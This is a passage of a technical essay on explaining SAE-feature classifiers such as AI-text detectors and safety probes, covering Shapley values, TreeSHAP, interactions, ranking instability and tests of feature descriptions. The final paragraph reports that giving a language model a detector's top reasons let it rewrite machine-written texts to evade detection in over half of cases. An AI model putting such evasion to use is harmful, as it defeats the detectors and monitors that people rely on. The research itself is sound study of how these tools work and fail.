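| GAM | One curve value per feature | One curve per feature | Flatten its curve | Subtract the change in curve value |
| Single tree of depth five | One path of up to five tests | At most 32 leaves | Regrow the tree | Follow the new path |
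| Boosted ensemble | 150 leaf scores, each after up to six tests | Up to 9,600 leaves | Set the column to zero, or retrain | Rerun the texts |

Dugan and colleagues show such a list of reasons for a peer review that GPT-4o wrote. Their linear head gave the review an 82% probability of being machine-written. Twenty-two features together added 2.22 to the log-odds, five others subtracted 0.18, and the constant subtracted 0.51. The largest contribution, from a feature for "innovative" and similar words, was 0.27. The seven largest contributions made up about 60% of the 2.22, so even for a linear head, a short list can leave out much of the evidence behind a score.

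In another example, an AI-written answer about a newborn's blood test, one feature contributed 2.10 of the final log-odds of 2.14. An auditor can subtract that contribution and see that the probability would fall from 89% to 51%.

The effect of removing a feature is harder to predict in a boosted ensemble than in a linear probe. If the team sets the feature's column to zero, every text takes the zero branch wherever a tree tests that feature. The classifier then also loses any evidence from other features tested on the other branch. The team can quickly measure the effect by rerunning stored texts, but can't work it out from a list of weights. Retraining without the feature changes even more, because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

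Dugan and colleagues list between 52 and 201 features per linear head. They seem to count only features with positive weights, since they analyse 124 features for a head listed at 71, so the full rules would be somewhat longer. Their XGBoost model can have 9,600 leaves. The GAM of Xiong and colleagues is even larger, with 1,000 curves of up to 32 steps each. But an auditor can read each of its curves separately, whereas a leaf score can only be interpreted together with the tests that lead to it.

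### Shapley values

The usual way to explain a boosted ensemble's score is to divide it among the features with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

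Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's score given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $j$.

In the earlier example of malware and antivirus evasion, the log-odds of harm are −4.60 with neither feature, −2.20 with either one alone, and 2.94 with both, which includes an interaction of about 2.7. If an unknown feature counts as zero, the Shapley values for a text with both features are:

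| Order | Malware | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Malware first | 2.40 | 5.14 |
| Evasion first | 5.14 | 2.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.77 | 3.77 |

Each feature gets its own 2.40 plus half the interaction. The two values add up to the full rise of 7.54, but a reader can't tell from them that the features work together, because an additive head in which each feature adds 3.77 would give exactly the same explanation.

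This matters when the auditor tries to predict the effect of a change. Subtracting 3.77 for evasion gives a predicted 30% probability of harm without it, but the model's actual probability for malware alone is 10%.

Computing Shapley values directly requires a sum over every subset of features, which is impossible for thousands of columns. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which passes through each tree once and tracks what share of the subsets reaches each leaf. Its running time grows with $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$, or about 350,000 basic steps for the ensemble in the table. TreeSHAP averages over the values of unknown features instead of setting them to zero. If each feature fires independently in a tenth of the texts, both attributions in the example become 3.5.

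Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people to divide the credit between the symptoms in a small tree where disease risk is high only if a patient has both a fever and a cough. An even split was the most common answer. That may well be the fairest way to share credit, but an auditor can't tell from it what happens when one symptom goes away.

Simpler importance scores can be worse. Two common ones are the total gain from a feature's splits and the number of times the trees split on it. In a second tree, Lundberg and colleagues gave the cough an extra effect of its own, but both scores then ranked it below the fever.

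### Finding the interactions

Plotting a feature's Shapley value against its activation over many texts can reveal that features interact. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that Shapley values recover the curves of a GAM exactly when the method fills in unknown features independently of the known ones. All the points for a feature in a GAM then lie on one curve. If a model has interactions, the points scatter, because a feature's Shapley value also depends on the other features in the text. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) derives this dependence for trees and contrasts it with a linear model, where the Shapley value is the feature's weight times its activation's distance from the average.

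To find out which features interact, an auditor can compute SHAP interaction values. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes them as a matrix that separates each feature's own effect from the effects it shares with others. For the malware example, again with unknown features at zero, the matrix is:

| | Malware | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 2.40 | 1.37 |
| Evasion | 1.37 | 2.40 |

The two entries of 1.37 add up to the interaction of 2.74, so the combination is now visible.

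Computing the full matrix takes about $M$ times as many steps as computing the Shapley values. With 128 selected features, that is about 44 million steps per text, which is still manageable. Reading the results is harder than computing them. Two features can interact only if they share a path in some tree, but 150 trees of depth six can contain up to 38,700 such pairs, as well as interactions among up to six features. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to compute interactions of any order in a single pass through each tree, but each extra order makes the explanation longer.

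An auditor may also ask about the alarm instead of the score, such as which features are enough to guarantee the alarm whatever values the others take. For a linear head or a GAM, the auditor can pick features one at a time, starting with those that matter most, until the rest can no longer cancel the alarm.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that even checking whether a given set of features is enough to determine a tree ensemble's decision is intractable in general. This remains true when every tree is small, but not when there are only a few trees. Computing Shapley values for the alarm itself is also intractable. TreeSHAP avoids this problem by explaining the score, which is a sum over trees, so it can handle each tree separately. These are worst-case results, and a particular ensemble may be easier.

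### Explain a complex model or use a simpler one?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that teams should use models people can read, rather than explain black boxes afterward. Her main objection to such explanations is that they can't be fully faithful, because a fully faithful explanation could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which ones.

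Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered, and accused COMPAS of bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model could imitate the scores without using the same inputs.

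This objection applies only partly to TreeSHAP, which works on the ensemble itself and produces values that add up exactly to the score. Rudin also objects that explanations often leave out too much. That applies more to TreeSHAP, since Shapley values leave out which features work together.

She also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When the columns are meaningful, she finds little difference between simple and complex models. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The evidence on SAE features is mixed. Xiong and colleagues' GAM beat XGBoost, but on familiar texts, Dugan and colleagues' readable linear head missed about twice as many machine-written texts as XGBoost did.

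Rudin's standard is also hard for simple heads to meet. She cites research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, but a typical text activates up to about 100 of the features in those linear heads. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites a study of two public policy problems, where readable models weren't necessarily easier to explain than black boxes.

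*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can help even if it doesn't reproduce a model's reasoning. It cites an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input, which is the auditor's fourth task. In another, radiologists found lung lesions more accurately when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. But it also cites studies in which people trusted meaningless explanations as much as real ones, or did worse with explanations than without. A safety team would have to test its own reviewers, for instance by asking them to predict how a score will change after an edit.

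It also matters who gives the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that post-hoc explanations are of very limited use when the people giving and receiving them have conflicting interests, and suggests that outsiders examine the system directly. A team debugging its own probe doesn't have this conflict, but a company explaining the probe's decision to a blocked user or a regulator may.

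### Unstable rankings

Correlated columns can make explanations change from one training run to the next. If an SAE has split one concept into two correlated columns, the first tree uses whichever has slightly higher gain. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the remaining errors then give the same column a slight advantage, so later trees keep using it. Another run might rely on the other column and make nearly the same predictions.

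They measured this by training models repeatedly, ranking the features by average absolute Shapley value, and calculating the rank correlation between runs. On simulated data with groups of five columns correlated at 0.9, the rank correlation was 0.958 for a single tuned model and 0.938 for one very large model. Averaging the Shapley values of separately trained models raised it to about 0.977. These differences are small, but on a breast cancer dataset with many near-duplicate columns, the rank correlation was only 0.38 for single models and 0.93 for their averaging method.

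A safety team can run the same test on its own probe. It needs to draw a new sample of training rows for each run, or let each tree see only some of the columns. XGBoost uses all rows and columns by default, so changing only the random seed would normally produce the same trees again. The Feature Stability Index of Caraker and colleagues then shows which features are affected:

$$\mathrm{FSI}_j = \frac{\text{average over texts of the standard deviation of } \phi_j \text{ across models}}{\text{average size of } \phi_j}$$

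A feature with high importance and a high index probably belongs to a correlated group.

Shapley values averaged over 30 models don't explain any one of them, so a team that deploys a single model would be giving reasons that come partly from the other 29. If the team deploys the average of all 30 scores, the averaged Shapley values are exact, but the ensemble has 30 times as many trees. The team could instead add up the values within each correlated group and report the group as one reason, which takes less compute.

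Linear heads can be unstable too. If two columns are identical, an L1 penalty is the same however the head divides the weight between them, while an L2 penalty is lowest when the weight is split evenly. With any head, if a team removes one feature of a correlated group and retrains, another may take its place. This would matter for a spurious feature like the one for formatting instructions in Anthropic's bioweapons classifier.

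### No head is clearer than its columns

All these explanations consist of feature names, so they are only as good as the descriptions. Dugan and colleagues therefore test each description before letting a head use the feature. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, writes the description from ten texts, then uses it to predict how strongly the feature fires in each of 50 texts. The feature's score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the real activations. The filter keeps features that score above 0.7. At a stricter threshold of 0.85, it keeps 9,355 of the 65,536 unmodified SAE features.

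A high score doesn't guarantee an informative description. One feature that passed the 0.7 threshold is described as "words and phrases related to common discourse or importance markers", which would hardly help a user who wants to appeal. In the example of the newborn's blood test, the decisive feature supposedly detects phrases that AI models use "when declining personal questions", but it fired on "Please note that" in medical advice.

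A description can also score highly but be too broad, as with the earlier feature for "don't stop" and "can't stop". Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of their descriptions into search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of the patterns matched almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

The filter also doesn't test whether a feature should count as evidence. The feature for double colons after bold headings has a clear description and a score of 0.86, but it may reflect only a quirk of how GPT-4o formats reviews. The clear description at least lets a person notice this and decide whether to keep the feature.

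### Testing the reasons by rewriting the text

Dugan and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions and contributions predict how the detector's output changes when the text is edited. They took 1,000 texts from each of two collections, half of them machine-written. For each of up to 50 active features per text, they asked Gemini to rewrite the text, removing only the described feature. They compared the resulting change in log-odds with the change from setting the feature to zero inside the detector.

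| | General texts | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two changes | 0.36 to 0.62 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Features for which both changes had the same sign | 60% to 81% | 89% to 99% |

The ranges cover three versions of the SAEs, each with and without the description filter. The filter raised the correlation in every case. For one peer-review detector, the correlation was 0.78 among features with the lowest description scores and 0.87 among those with the highest.

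The weaker results on general texts come partly from the rewriting. Many of the most common features in those texts fire on punctuation or sentence boundaries, which a rewrite can rarely remove without changing the meaning. Rewrites also change other features. One feature fires on capitalised words at the start of sentences. Setting it to zero lowered the log-odds by 0.23 on average, but rewriting the text lowered them by 1.60.

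All of these tests used linear heads, where a feature's contribution doesn't depend on other features. Agreement would probably be weaker for boosted trees, because a rewrite that disturbs other features can change the target feature's contribution.

Dugan and colleagues also gave Gemini a detector's ten largest reasons for each verdict and asked it to rewrite machine-written texts to pass as human. Within three rounds of rewriting, 53% to 63% of the general texts that the detectors had caught passed as human, compared with 5% to 9% when Gemini was asked only to make them sound more human. This suggests that the listed reasons drive the detectors' decisions, but it also means that a company that shows users these reasons is helping them evade the detector. One type of peer-review detector was harder to evade, with only 20% to 22% of texts passing, because it spread its evidence over about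 150 features, too many for a list of ten to cover.
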